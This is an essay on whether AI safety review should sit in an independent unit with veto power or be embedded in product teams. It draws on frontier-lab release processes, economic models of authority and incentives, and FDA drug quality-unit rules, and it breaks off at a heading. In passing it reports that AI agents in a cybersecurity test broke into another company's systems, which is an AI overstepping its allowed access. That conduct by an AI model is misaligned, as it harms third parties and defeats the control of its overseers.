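# Should AI safety review be an independent unit with veto power or be embedded in product teams?

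## Two ways to organise safety review

At a company that develops AI, safety review is the internal check on whether the company may release a model and under what conditions. The company can assign this work to an independent unit, whose staff do not report to the managers whose products they review. It can also embed safety staff in the team that builds or ships the product, usually under that team's manager. The choice matters most in the weeks before a launch, when a reviewer thinks a model is not ready and a manager thinks it is.

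A company can have either independent safety review or a release veto without the other, though people often discuss them as one package. A release veto is the power to block a release even when the people who want to ship object, and they cannot override it on their own. An independent unit may lack a veto, and a company could in principle give one to an engineer on a product team.

### From training to release

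Training a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day) starts with pretraining, in which a neural network learns from a very large body of text and other data. In post-training, developers then adjust the model to work as an assistant and refuse dangerous requests. Along the way, they save snapshots of the model for testers to examine.

Anthropic described the rest of the sequence in its April 2026 system card (the public report that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. Staff evaluated several snapshots of the model, including a "helpful only" version that shows what it can do without safeguards. Outside groups, including government organisations, tested for dangerous abilities such as helping with cyberattacks or weapons. Subject experts then wrote up their findings, and colleagues commented on them. Finally, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer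 received these reports and determined how the new model changed the company's published risk assessment.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out a similar documented review process, and OpenAI (2026) still described the framework in May as the foundation of its approach. Every covered model goes through automated tests, and staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, a second document, the Safeguards Report, lists the ways it could cause severe harm and the protections against each. Severe harm here means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. An internal advisory group reads both reports and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides.

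Developers release models in stages. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to a large group of its own staff on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's internal systems. This was Anthropic's first such review before internal use. Testing then showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners, for cyber defence. Two months after the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic (2026) released a more capable model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has classifiers that detect requests in risky fields and block them or pass them to a less capable model. Claude Mythos 5, for vetted partners, has some of those safeguards lifted. OpenAI began its GPT-5.6 release with a limited preview for trusted partners, at the US government's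 request.

A reviewer can object to further training, use inside the company, limited access, or general release. By the time a reviewer objects to general release, the company has already paid for the training run and probably has a release date in mind.

### What commercial pressure looks like

The launch date is the plainest form of pressure on safety review. Anthropic wrote that it had favoured the robustness and coverage of Fable 5's classifiers over their precision "in order to launch Fable more quickly", and would improve precision afterwards. This meant more false alarms for users but did not obviously weaken protection, so a hurried release is not necessarily unsafe.

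Rivals add to the pressure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A rival's release can even change the standard a reviewer applies. Under its framework, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protections. Before doing so, it must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce it publicly. It must also stay more protective than the other developer.

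Revenue is another source of pressure. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, had made a profit for two quarters running, and boasted of a potential market of 30 trillion dollars. Karpf was criticising Amodei, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had also warned that commercial incentives could drive a "race to the bottom". Reviewers feel this pressure as a shortage of time. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside specialists describe examining a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) from Google's AI laboratory. They assumed that developers under "intense commercial pressure" would want quick reviews.

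### Who reports to whom

In an independent unit, testers report to a head of safety review, who reports to the chief executive or a board committee. A product manager who wants to release the model in March can argue with the testers but cannot cut their pay or reassign them. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a single large project to build human-level AI, divides the work between two such units. An internal audit team would check that staff follow the safety protocols and that the protocols work. A risk monitoring team would estimate the danger of catastrophe at each major checkpoint, including pretraining, post-training and internal use, and forecast it several steps ahead.

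Under embedded review, a safety engineer sits with the team building a product such as a coding assistant. The engineer attends planning meetings, writes tests while the design is still open, and reports to the product lead, who also owns the launch date. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), an interview study of people who work on AI ethics in companies, illustrates the daily contact involved. Product teams wrote documentation for each launch, named individuals approved the various stages, and ethics staff worked with the teams on new requirements before release. One interviewee called the review "just another thing that teams have to go through". Because product teams expected the review, they had to think about harms in advance. However, the ethics staff in the study had their own teams, so the study illustrates the working relationship better than the reporting line.

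A mixed model keeps the embedded staff and adds a small central group that sets standards and hears disputes, so a safety engineer who loses an argument with the product lead can appeal to it. Practitioners tend to say they want this arrangement. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing RAI Requires a Central Team* reports the views of 12 specialists on whether a company should centralise its responsible AI (RAI) work. Half agreed that it should, but 11 of the 12 described some combination of central and local management. At the chip maker Intel, for example, a council drawn from several departments reviews AI projects throughout their life, and a researcher there recommended adding "champions" inside the teams. Twelve opinions about corporate AI in general are weak evidence of what works at a frontier laboratory, but the article usefully warns that a central team without clear decision rights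 has responsibility but no authority.

### Veto and advice, delay and refusal

If a reviewer has only an advisory role, the company can still ship a model after a damning report. OpenAI's advisory group has this kind of role. The company's leadership can decide without it, and OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster". Candelon, Evgeniou and Courtaux (2022), in *Your business needs an A.I. watchdog*, argued instead that every company that uses AI should have a review board with a veto, and that the board's head should sign off on each project as a bank's chief risk officer does. They cited as a warning an outside advisory council that Google set up in 2019 and dissolved after eight days. Nobody had made clear to whom the council would report or which executives would act on its advice.

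Few vetoes are absolute, because a board of directors can normally overrule anyone in the company. A reviewer's veto still has force when the people pushing for a launch have to persuade someone else to lift it. If the chief executive is pushing for the launch and can lift the veto alone, the veto is only advisory for that release.

A delay also differs from a refusal. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, and certain larger runs for longer, after AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) records that the company also delayed the release of its model Astra while it strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI judged them sufficient on 1 September and later deployed the model to outside users. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview from general release, without setting a date, was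 closer to a refusal, although selected partners did get the model. Anthropic said its own safety policy had not required the restriction.

Whether to refuse a model's release outright is now a practical question. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November that staff at the two companies thought some models might be too powerful ever to release. A delay loses the company some weeks of sales and perhaps a lead over a rival, while a refusal may mean writing off the whole model. Managers can tolerate a reviewer who wins delays but never a refusal, and a delay they would have chosen anyway is poor evidence that the reviewer had any power.

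### The case for each arrangement

An independent reviewer can reject a launch without risking their career, which protects their judgement from sales targets. The manager who owns a launch gains when it goes ahead, while much of the harm from a bad release would fall on strangers. A reviewer who depends on that manager for a bonus or promotion has a reason to read an unclear test result generously, and may do so without noticing. Unclear results are common with frontier models. Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos Preview had reached the top of the scale on many of its most objective tests, which left the company relying on noisy trends and the impressions of internal users. When the evidence has no pass mark, the decision depends heavily on who interprets it and what that person stands to lose.

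Reviewers embedded in product teams learn about problems early and have the trust of the people who can fix them. Hyperdimensional's *On AI Alignment and 'Superalignment'*, a newsletter essay from May 2024, argues that a separate safety team becomes an internal police force, creating an "us vs. them" feeling that leads engineers to discount its warnings, including the correct ones. Distance also limits what the team can see, since nobody outside the work can follow every part of a complex system. The essay adds that safety work and product work overlap. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as a safety technique and then made ChatGPT a mass product. An engineer who is present from the start can easily have a fault designed out, while a reviewer at the end can only ask for a patch or a postponement. *Safety cases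 for frontier AI* (2024) supports part of this argument, observing that more independent reviewers, such as an ethics board, may have less time and less hands-on expertise than an internal safety team.

Advocates of independence fear that a reviewer will see a danger but keep quiet or be overruled, while advocates of embedding fear that the reviewer will miss it or not be believed. Hyperdimensional's own examples include the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, where safety staff had raised the problems and managers ignored them. The essay attributes this partly to an organisation that treated safety as a box to tick. Someone who favours a veto could cite the same accidents as proof that the safety staff needed one. Even Hyperdimensional considers some centralised oversight essential.

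### Seven features

The following sections compare safety review arrangements on seven features, because an organisation chart does not determine which of these failures a company will suffer. An independent unit or an embedded reviewer can have or lack any of the seven.

1. Who makes the final decision, and what an override costs. An override is a decision to release against the reviewer's recommendation. It is harder to make lightly if the person responsible has to write down the reasons and someone higher up reads them.
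2. The default, meaning what happens if the reviewer does nothing. Either the product stays blocked until the reviewer signs, or it ships unless the reviewer objects in time. An overworked reviewer holds up launches under the first rule and misses them under the second.
3. Who appoints, pays and removes the reviewer. This can undo a veto before anyone uses it, because executives who must live with a veto have a motive to give it to somebody agreeable. A sharper critic with no veto might then do more good.
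4. A direct line to the board. Without one, the directors hear about a dispute only from the executives who are party to it.
5. The reviewer's own access to data and tests. A reviewer who sees only the product team's summary is judging the summary. *Safety cases for frontier AI* lists powers to gather information, and access to the model itself, among the things a review body would ideally have.
6. Staff and time. The six specialists who reviewed the DeepMind safety case had experience in safety assurance, AI governance, machine learning and model evaluation between them, and expected most successful review teams to need a similar range. A right to refuse is worth little to one person with two days to read the file.
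7. An outside body that can punish an override, such as a regulator. Candelon and colleagues suggested something milder, a review board that can publish its recommendations and declare whether the company followed them. That exposes an override to criticism, but carries no penalty of its own.

### Why drug factories and banks

Frontier AI companies have made formal release decisions for only a few years, and outsiders seldom learn what happened in a dispute. Older industries have longer records. The main comparisons here are drug factories and banks, because outside authorities tell both to keep internal reviewers. US law makes a quality unit in each drug factory responsible for approving or rejecting every batch, and bank supervisors look for three lines of defence: the business units, an independent risk function and internal audit. There is also evidence of how reviewers in both industries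 fared. The US Food and Drug Administration publishes warning letters that list the rules a firm has broken, and researchers have studied bank risk officers statistically and through reports on particular failures.

The comparison has limits. A factory reviewer checks each batch against a written specification and sees many similar batches. A bank's risk officer has years of data on loan losses. A frontier model reviewer sees a few releases a year, each with abilities that earlier models lacked, and has to judge harms that may never have happened before. Reviewers and managers are therefore likely to disagree more often about AI models and to find those disagreements harder to settle with data.

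## What economic theory says about independent reviewers

Economists have long studied how a firm should divide decisions among people with different information and goals. Four of their models are relevant to safety review, although they describe company managers, traders, teachers and advocates. The models give good reasons to separate reviewers from product teams. They also show how a reviewer with a veto and a separate reporting line can end up approving nearly everything.

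### Authority on paper and in practice

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished the right to decide (formal authority) from effective control over decisions (real authority). In their model, a superior and a subordinate choose one project, or none, from at least three that look identical at first. The superior's best project would earn her a profit of B. The subordinate may prefer a different one, perhaps because it is easier to carry out or helps his career, and if the firm adopts his favourite, she can expect only a fraction α of B. Both can put effort into learning what the projects are worth, and the superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e.

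A superior who has learned the facts picks her own favourite and overrules the subordinate if she has to. A superior who has learned nothing accepts his proposal, since a project chosen blindly could be much worse. Before subtracting the cost of her own effort, her expected profit is therefore

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B.

In AI safety review, the superior is a safety reviewer who can veto releases, and the subordinate is a product team. In a hypothetical example, the reviewer learns the facts independently 30% of the time and the team does so 80% of the time. Out of every 100 decisions, all of which the reviewer formally controls, the reviewer's own judgement settles only 30. In another 56, the team's proposal goes through on the team's word, and in the remaining 14 nobody knows enough to propose anything.

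When a superior is overloaded or rushed, real authority shifts further towards the team. A superior with many subordinates has less attention for each, and one deciding on a product with a short commercial life will investigate only briefly, because every week of checking loses a week of sales. Aghion and Tirole mention the outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only once it is finished. A reviewer who first sees a model in the week before launch is in a similar position. Bouvard and Lee's *Risk Management Failures* (2016) models how this pressure spreads between financial firms that race for the same trades. Time pressure makes risk management more expensive, and a firm that drops it adds to the time pressure on its rivals. Each firm can therefore be rational in dropping it even though all of them end up worse off.

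The rubber-stamping result assumes that the superior would rather have the subordinate's favourite project than no project at all. This assumption fits frontier AI badly, because a reviewer who suspects that an AI model could help someone build a weapon would rather have no release. Aghion and Tirole note in a footnote that if one of the projects would harm the superior, and the subordinate can give her verifiable evidence, she can withhold approval until he shows that his proposal is not the harmful one. So a reviewer who knows little can still have real power, provided that releases are blocked by default and the team can produce proof that an outsider can check. Such proof is harder to produce when a model has reached the top of the scale on the available tests, as Mythos Preview did on many of Anthropic's.

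A veto can also reduce how much information people gather and share. A subordinate gains from learning the facts only if he isn't overruled, so he works until the marginal cost of his effort equals (1 − E) × b, where E is the probability that his superior learns the facts herself and b is his private benefit from getting his way. The more closely she watches, the less he investigates. If she gives him the formal right to decide, he works harder and she works less. If their interests differ widely, a subordinate who expects to be overruled will also withhold information that would make her investigation easier. If their interests are close enough, he may share more under her authority than he would if the decision were his. Advocates of embedded review worry about this withholding, which, judging by the model, should be worst where the product team sees the reviewer as an opponent.

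Aghion and Tirole also consider an arrangement in which the subordinate can start a project without permission and the superior can stop it later, at a cost. The superior then steps in only when the loss from letting the project continue exceeds the cost of stopping it. A reviewer who has to recall a model after launch would likewise tolerate many problems that would have justified a refusal beforehand. Whether a launch needs prior approval therefore matters even if the same person holds the same formal power.

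### When independent risk managers fail

After the bank losses of the 2007–09 financial crisis, Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, in *Financial Risk Management*, asked why risk managers who were independent of the trading desks had failed to restrain them. In their model, a trader chooses between two assets with the same average value, one riskier than the other. A public signal indicates which asset will pay off and is right with probability p > ½. The trader earns more if the risky asset succeeds than if the safer one does, and loses nothing if either fails. A risk manager learns how much of the bank's scarce capital the purchase would use, then approves or rejects it.

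A risk manager can be useful without rejecting many trades, because a trader who expects resistance to a bad proposal will make a better one. The authors call an outcome "reactive" if the trader always follows the signal. An invented example shows how much this depends on the risk manager's pay. Suppose the signal is right 75% of the time and the cost of capital is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range. If the risk manager approved everything, the trader would follow the signal only as long as the risky asset paid the trader less than 3 times as much as the safer one. A risk manager who earns the same from either asset is three times as likely to approve the asset that fits the signal, which raises the limit to 9. But if the risk manager's reward rises with success in the same proportion as the trader's, the limit drops back to 3, and the bank gains nothing from having an independent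 risk manager.

This matters for AI companies because reviewers who report separately to the board may still own shares, which could jump in value after a successful launch. Landier and colleagues found that independence also weakens when traders' pay rises more steeply with large gains, when the assets become riskier, and when the signal is noisy. In the invented example, a signal that is right 60% of the time lowers the limit under a risk manager on flat pay from 9 to 2.25. Evaluations of frontier models are often noisy, so a product team may reasonably hope to get a doubtful model approved.

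In the model, the bank can also correct the trader's behaviour by charging the risk manager more capital for approving an asset despite an unfavourable signal. A large enough charge always works, unless the information is poor or the bank bases the charge on market prices that understate the risk. A similar rule at an AI company might require a reviewer to defend to the board any approval that contradicts a test result, but its effectiveness would depend on the quality of the tests.

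Even reviewers on a flat salary can be swayed by favours. Traders can offer a risk manager a lucrative job on the trading desk in return for lax supervision. Landier and colleagues showed that under some conditions such side payments undo the benefit of independence. The danger grows with the gap between what the trader and the risk manager would earn if a risky trade succeeded, because a trader with more to gain can offer a bigger favour. Flat pay for reviewers therefore protects their judgement but widens that gap. Landier and colleagues cite Société Générale's inquiry into the fraud by its trader Jérôme Kerviel, which mentioned collusion by an employee whose job was to process trades. One case does not show how common such arrangements are, but a company that moves its safety reviewers into well-paid product jobs should expect the prospect of such a job to influence some of their reviews.

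### Two duties, one measured

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers employees who have several duties and limited attention. The employer pays them a fixed sum plus a commission on whatever it can measure. The commission makes employees work harder, but it also draws their attention away from duties that aren't measured. The paper's leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Teachers would then spend more time on the basic skills in the test and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the test misses.

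The strongest version of the result concerns a contractor renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the contractor's attention to detail, and the job is worthless without some of that attention. Any bonus for punctuality would make the contractor focus only on the schedule, so the best contract pays a fixed fee with no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

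An embedded safety engineer is in a similar position. Everyone can see whether the product shipped in March, while an accident that did not happen leaves no record. If the engineer's bonus depends on the launch, the model predicts less care over safety. To avoid this, the company can stop rewarding the engineer for the launch or give the work that is hard to measure to somebody else. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that when an employer divides many small tasks between two workers with identical abilities, it should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other those that are hardest to measure. In their model, the worker with the measurable tasks should get strong financial incentives and a heavier load, and no two workers should be responsible for the same task.

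That is a respectable argument for an independent unit, but it depends on the employer being able to group tasks however it likes, which is often untrue of safety review. Holmstrom and Milgrom warned that maintaining quality and producing output "cannot always be separated", and making an AI model safe is often part of making it work. They also found that the case for rewarding a measured task is stronger when work on it makes the unmeasured task easier. An engineer who understands a coding assistant from helping to build it may find its dangerous failures with much less effort than an outsider would.

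Flat pay for embedded staff keeps this advantage but creates another problem. Employees in the model enjoy a certain amount of work for its own sake, and on a fixed wage they are willing to divide their time as the employer prefers. An embedded engineer would usually follow the product lead's preferences. The company would have to change the product lead's incentives too, or let someone else set the safety engineer's priorities.

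### Separate advocates

A trial, like a safety review, is supposed to find the truth, yet courts ask one lawyer to prosecute and another to defend the accused. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why this can work better than asking one neutral person to investigate both sides. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates the model and extends it to advocates who investigate one after the other.

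Suppose a company has released a model to selected partners, and a decision-maker can leave it there, open it to everyone, or withdraw it. There may be evidence for opening it, for withdrawing it, for both, or for neither. Searching for evidence takes effort that the decision-maker cannot verify. She can see the evidence that turns up, but a contract cannot refer to it, so she has to base rewards on the final decision. If a single investigator finds strong evidence on both sides, the findings cancel out and the model stays with the partners, which is the same decision she would reach if the investigator had not searched.

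Suppose, with invented figures, that each search for evidence takes one unit of effort and succeeds 40% of the time. A single investigator receives a bonus whenever the decision moves away from the existing position. Searching one side earns the bonus 40% of the time, and searching both earns it 48% of the time, because the decision moves only if exactly one search succeeds. The second search adds only 8 percentage points, so the bonus must be worth at least 12.5 units of effort to justify it. If each search succeeds at least half the time, no bonus is large enough. Two advocates, each paid when the decision goes their way, will do both searches between them for a bonus of about 4.2 units each.

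If a release review asks one embedded engineer to establish both that a product is ready and that it is dangerous, the engineer will search less hard for evidence than two people assigned to opposite sides. In this model, a third person hears both advocates and decides. The model therefore supports an independent unit that argues against releases more than one that can forbid them. OpenAI's advisory group is closer to this arrangement than a reviewer with a veto would be, provided its members see their job as finding reasons against a release.

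Beniers and colleagues showed that a company can offer a lower total reward if the two advocates search in turn, because it can set the second advocate's reward after seeing what the first one found. When both search at once and one finds evidence early, the other has less reason to continue, unless the company also pays for a decision to leave things unchanged. However, searching in turn makes the decision slower or the search less thorough. For a model release, the product team would present its case and the reviewers would then get protected time to challenge it. Managers under pressure to launch will be reluctant to grant that time. The economic model also assumes that advocates cannot forge or hide evidence, which is easily violated when a product team chooses which tests to run and which results to pass on.

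### A worked example

An example with invented numbers illustrates the tradeoff between the two arrangements. Suppose a company considers 100 releases, 10 of which are unsafe. Embedded reviewers know the products well and spot 9 of the 10, but they give way to the product manager on 6 of these and stop only 3. They also stop 2 safe releases by mistake. An independent unit knows the products less well and spots only 6 of the unsafe releases, but it stops all 6. It also stops 8 safe releases by mistake.

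| Out of 100 releases, 10 of them unsafe | Embedded reviewers | Independent unit |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe releases spotted | 9 | 6 |
| Unsafe releases stopped | 3 | 6 |
| Unsafe releases shipped | 7 | 4 |
| Safe releases stopped needlessly | 2 | 8 |

The independent unit catches 3 more unsafe releases but also makes 6 more needless stops, so it is the better choice when an unsafe release does more than twice as much harm as a needless stop. A model that could cause mass casualties easily meets that condition. For a writing assistant whose worst fault is an embarrassing reply, a company might reasonably choose embedded reviewers.

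The result is sensitive to how often embedded reviewers give way, which in the example is two thirds of the time. If they give way on a share g of the dangers they spot, they stop 9 × (1 − g) unsafe releases. This equals the independent unit's 6 when g is one third, and embedded review is then better overall because it stops fewer safe releases. If embedded reviewers give way half the time, the independent unit stops 1.5 more unsafe releases, but it is the better choice only if an unsafe release does more than 4 times as much harm as a needless stop. These calculations hold the embedded reviewers' needless stops at 2, which favors them, since reviewers who stood firm more often would probably stop more safe releases too.

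The point at which the two designs tie depends on how much knowledge the company loses by separating reviewers from product teams. If the independent unit spotted 8 unsafe releases, embedded staff would have to give way on fewer than one in nine to do better. If it spotted only 3, they could give way on almost two thirds and still do better. The case for independence therefore needs evidence both that embedded reviewers often back down and that outsiders can learn enough to spot most dangers. Evidence against either would favor embedding. The independent unit must also stand firm, which Landier and colleagues give reasons to doubt. If it gave way on half of the dangers it spotted, it would stop 3 unsafe releases, no more than the embedded reviewers, and still stop 8 safe ones.

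### Deming and the end of the production line

The calculation leaves out what embedded engineers say is their main purpose, which is to keep unsafe products from reaching the final check. W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who advised Japanese manufacturers from 1950, made the classic argument for this kind of work when he told managers to "cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality." An inspector at the end of the line finds some defects but prevents none, so managers who rely on inspection have accepted that their factory will keep producing them.

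Futurium's *You Cannot Inspect Safety Into a System*, a community post from 2026, applies the argument to AI. It describes red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), evaluations and output filters as inspection, and notes that testers can try only a tiny fraction of what millions of users will ask. A factory engineer can also see a cracked weld, but even a model's developers often cannot see why it produced an answer. These points about the limits of testing are sensible, but the post also promotes its author's own technique for stabilising a model's internal states without giving any results for it. Its suggestion that better design could make much of today's safety work obsolete therefore deserves less weight.

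In the invented example, early prevention can reverse the ranking. Embedded reviewers let through 7 of every 10 unsafe models, and the independent unit lets through 4. If the embedded engineers' earlier work halves the number of unsafe models from 10 to 5, an average of 3.5 will ship, compared with 4 under an independent unit that reviews models only at the end. The two arrangements are equally safe if early work reduces the number of unsafe models to about 5.7. A firm with strong reasons to believe its embedded staff prevent nearly half of all unsafe models has a serious case for keeping them in product teams.

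However, a final veto is still useful alongside prevention. If the same early work leaves 5 unsafe models and an independent unit then checks them, only 2 will ship. A reader who replied to the Futurium post similarly observed that mature high-risk industries usually combine safe design with monitoring in use and later oversight. Deming objected to dependence on inspection, but a company can inspect its products without depending on inspection alone. Prevention and final review compete mainly for skilled people, since an engineer who joins the central unit no longer attends design meetings. Product teams may also leave safety to the final check once they trust it.

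### What the models leave open

Economic theory can show which way an incentive pushes, but its models lack the numbers needed to choose between independent and embedded review. Holmstrom and Milgrom found some support for their model in ordinary business. Studies of electronics firms showed that the difficulty of measuring individual sales was the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales staff instead of outside agents. In fast food, franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants usually had no explicit incentive pay. These patterns suggest that firms respond to measurement problems, but they can't be used to estimate how many dangerous models a safety engineer with a launch bonus would let through.

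Real authority is particularly hard to observe. Aghion and Tirole suggested sending staff questionnaires, checking whose interests past decisions served, counting how often superiors overruled their subordinates, or finding out whom people in the organisation court. They warned that the count of overrulings needs correcting, because people avoid making proposals they expect to be rejected. At an AI company, a year without overrides could mean either that managers always accepted the reviewers' objections or that the reviewers had stopped raising them. Statistical studies of banks and interviews with embedded AI staff help narrow the estimates of how many known dangers reviewers give way on and how many outsiders miss. Measuring those shares, however, requires records of particular disputes inside particular firms.

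## Drug factories: the quality-unit rule and what inspectors found

Unlike the economic models, drug inspection records describe disputes inside particular firms. Since 1978, the FDA's rules have required every maker of finished drugs to have a quality unit. The agency's warning letters often give dates and test results, and occasionally describe who interfered in a decision. They show how a veto over release can fail even when it has the force of law.

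### A veto in four clauses

The quality unit, which the regulations call the "quality control unit", gets its powers from section 211.22. The section has four clauses and appears in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, as *Responsibilities of quality control unit*. Clause (a) gives the unit "the responsibility and authority to approve or reject" every ingredient, container, label, part-finished material and finished drug. The unit may also read production records to check for errors and make sure staff fully investigated any they found. It must approve or reject drugs that another company makes under contract.

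Under clause (b), the unit must have adequate laboratories for its tests. Clause (c) makes it responsible for approving the procedures and specifications that affect a drug's quality, so it has a say in the passing standard before anyone knows how a batch has done. Clause (d) requires the firm to put the unit's responsibilities and procedures in writing and follow them, which gives the unit something to cite when a manager in a hurry disputes its powers.

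Section 211.192 (*Production record review* in the eCFR) requires the quality unit to review and approve all production and control records before the firm releases a batch. The firm must also thoroughly investigate any unexplained discrepancy or failed specification, even if the batch has already gone out, and check other batches that might share the fault.

### One batch of cough syrup

When a cough syrup factory receives a drum of propylene glycol, a common solvent, it must hold the drum until the quality unit releases it for use. Someone must first test the solvent for diethylene glycol, a cheap and poisonous industrial chemical that suppliers sometimes substitute for it, by mistake or to save money. The FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* for fiscal 2025 (the year to September 2025) mentions deaths from this kind of contamination in The Gambia, Indonesia and Uzbekistan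 in 2022 and 2023.

Workers then mix the syrup, following a master record that the quality unit has approved. One person adds each ingredient, a second person checks, and the batch record lists who did what. At the end they compare the amount of syrup with the expected amount. If the recipe should give between 980 and 1,020 litres and the tank holds 1,050, they have an unexplained discrepancy, even if the syrup looks normal. The bottles go into quarantine in the warehouse while the laboratory measures the active ingredient and tests for microbes.

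Finally, a reviewer in the quality unit reads the whole file. If everything is in order, the reviewer signs and the warehouse can ship the bottles. If nobody can explain the extra 30 litres, the batch waits for an investigation. It also waits if the reviewer is ill or hasn't reached the file yet, because every batch is blocked by default until the reviewer signs. A sales manager who wants the syrup in shops by Friday therefore needs a signature from somebody in another department.

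An understaffed quality unit delays good medicine as well as bad, but the delay hurts the firm, which can hire more reviewers. If medicine shipped unless the unit objected, understaffing would harm patients instead, because bad medicine could reach them unreviewed.

### Independence in America and a named signatory in Europe

The FDA states the independence requirement in guidance rather than in section 211.22, which does not use the word "independent". The agency's 2006 guidance on quality systems says that manufacturing and the quality unit should normally remain independent of each other, though in very limited circumstances one person may do both jobs, preferably with periodic checks by somebody outside production. ICH Q7, an international guideline on active ingredients that the FDA has adopted, more directly calls for a quality unit "independent of production".

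Guidance does not bind firms the way regulation does, but inspectors act on it. *New Warning Letters*, a trade report, describes Rxhomeo, where the operators who manufactured the drugs also authorised their review and release. This was, in effect, the most extreme form of embedded review. The FDA concluded that the quality unit had failed in its responsibility.

The American rules are weaker on the other sources of independence. The two sections don't specify who appoints, pays or removes the head of the quality unit, and they don't give the unit a reporting line to the board. So a plant manager who cannot lawfully overrule the head of quality may still influence that person's promotion.

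The European Union relies on a named individual, the Qualified Person. Its 2001 directive on medicines requires every licensed manufacturer to have at least one, with a relevant scientific education and practical experience in testing medicines. Before a batch goes on sale, the Qualified Person certifies in a register that the firm made and checked it as the law and the product's marketing authorisation require. National authorities must ensure that Qualified Persons do this work, and may suspend one who faces disciplinary proceedings for neglecting it.

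A Qualified Person signs in their own name and could lose their profession, so they have a strong reason to refuse a doubtful batch. In a department, each reviewer can assume that a colleague has checked the questionable records. But a Qualified Person is usually an employee or contractor of the manufacturer, so they are still paid by the company whose batches they judge, and a manager may find one person easier to wear down than a department.

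Inspection results do not show which approach works better. The FDA reports that in fiscal 2025, 21.6% of inspections in the United States ended in "official action indicated", the most serious of three grades, compared with 10.7% in Europe. This difference should not be credited to the Qualified Person, because about half of American sites make medical gases, which very few foreign sites supply to the US market, and the FDA chooses many of its inspections based on risk.

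### What stands behind the signature

Under US law, a drug is "adulterated" if the methods, facilities or controls used to make it do not conform to good manufacturing practice, even if the drug itself is good. A manager who ships a batch without the quality unit's approval therefore cannot defend the decision by arguing that the drug was probably fine, that it later tested well, or that nobody fell ill.

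A warning letter is an early step in enforcement. The firm has 15 working days to reply, and the FDA reminds it that seizure of its products or a court injunction may follow without further notice. An injunction can put a factory under court supervision for years. For foreign factories, the agency can issue an import alert, which lets officials stop the firm's products at the border without examining each shipment. GMP Publishing's *FDA 2024 Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* counts 75 new import alerts and 105 warning letters in fiscal 2024.

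Executives also face personal liability. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president because the company had stored food in a rodent-infested warehouse. The president had not put the food there, but had the authority to prevent or correct the problem. The statute he was convicted under also covers drugs, and a first offence without intent to defraud can bring up to a year in prison. Prosecutors rarely use this power, so it is useful mostly as a warning that a head of quality can give a chief executive.

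The threat managers feel most often may be commercial. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that drug companies earn more from their newest products than from their older ones, so even a profitable firm wants a good reputation with the agency that will judge its next drug. The FDA examined nearly 10,000 applications and supplements from fiscal 2024 and 2025 that required a factory assessment. It reports that by May 2026 it had held up 12% of them over concerns about the factory, and that more than half of those holds involved factories with an existing or potential "official action" grade. Failure to write down or follow the quality unit's procedures was among the common citations behind the holds.

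A plant manager who overrides the quality unit to ship one batch of an old cough syrup therefore risks the company's next approval, which may be worth far more. The penalty also falls on people with more power than the plant manager, which gives them their own reasons to back the quality unit.

### How often inspectors fault the quality unit

Quality-unit violations have been the most cited for several years. In *FDA Warning Letters of the Fiscal Year 2022*, the training company Concept Heidelberg counted 42 letters to drug manufacturers that cited specific rules in this part of the regulations. Of these, 23 cited section 211.22, more than any other rule, and 19 cited section 211.192. The following year, 48 letters cited section 211.22, according to an interview with the FDA official Francis Godwin by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff.

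RAPS's *FDA official details top GMP violations cited in inspection reports* ranks findings for fiscal 2024 but gives no total number of letters. Inadequate oversight by the quality unit was again the most common finding, this time in the lists of observations that inspectors hand to a firm after a visit. In *What 2025 FDA Warning Letters Tell Us About GMP Compliance*, Pazhayattil, Ingram and Bhimavarapu (2025) reviewed 85 letters posted between January and early December 2025 and found 54 citations of section 211.22 and 22 of section 211.192. One letter can cite several clauses of the same section, so fewer than 54 of the 85 letters may have faulted the quality unit.

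These counts exaggerate how often someone overrode a veto. Godwin explained that the quality unit is responsible for seeing that the manufacturer meets the requirements "across the board". If the factory's water is dirty or its training is poor, an inspector can cite the quality unit for allowing it. Concept Heidelberg went further and attributed violations of all the other rules to failures of quality assurance. Only the letters show whether a citation of section 211.22 means that managers overruled the unit, that the unit never looked, or just that something went wrong in a factory where the unit was responsible for everything.

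### How the veto failed

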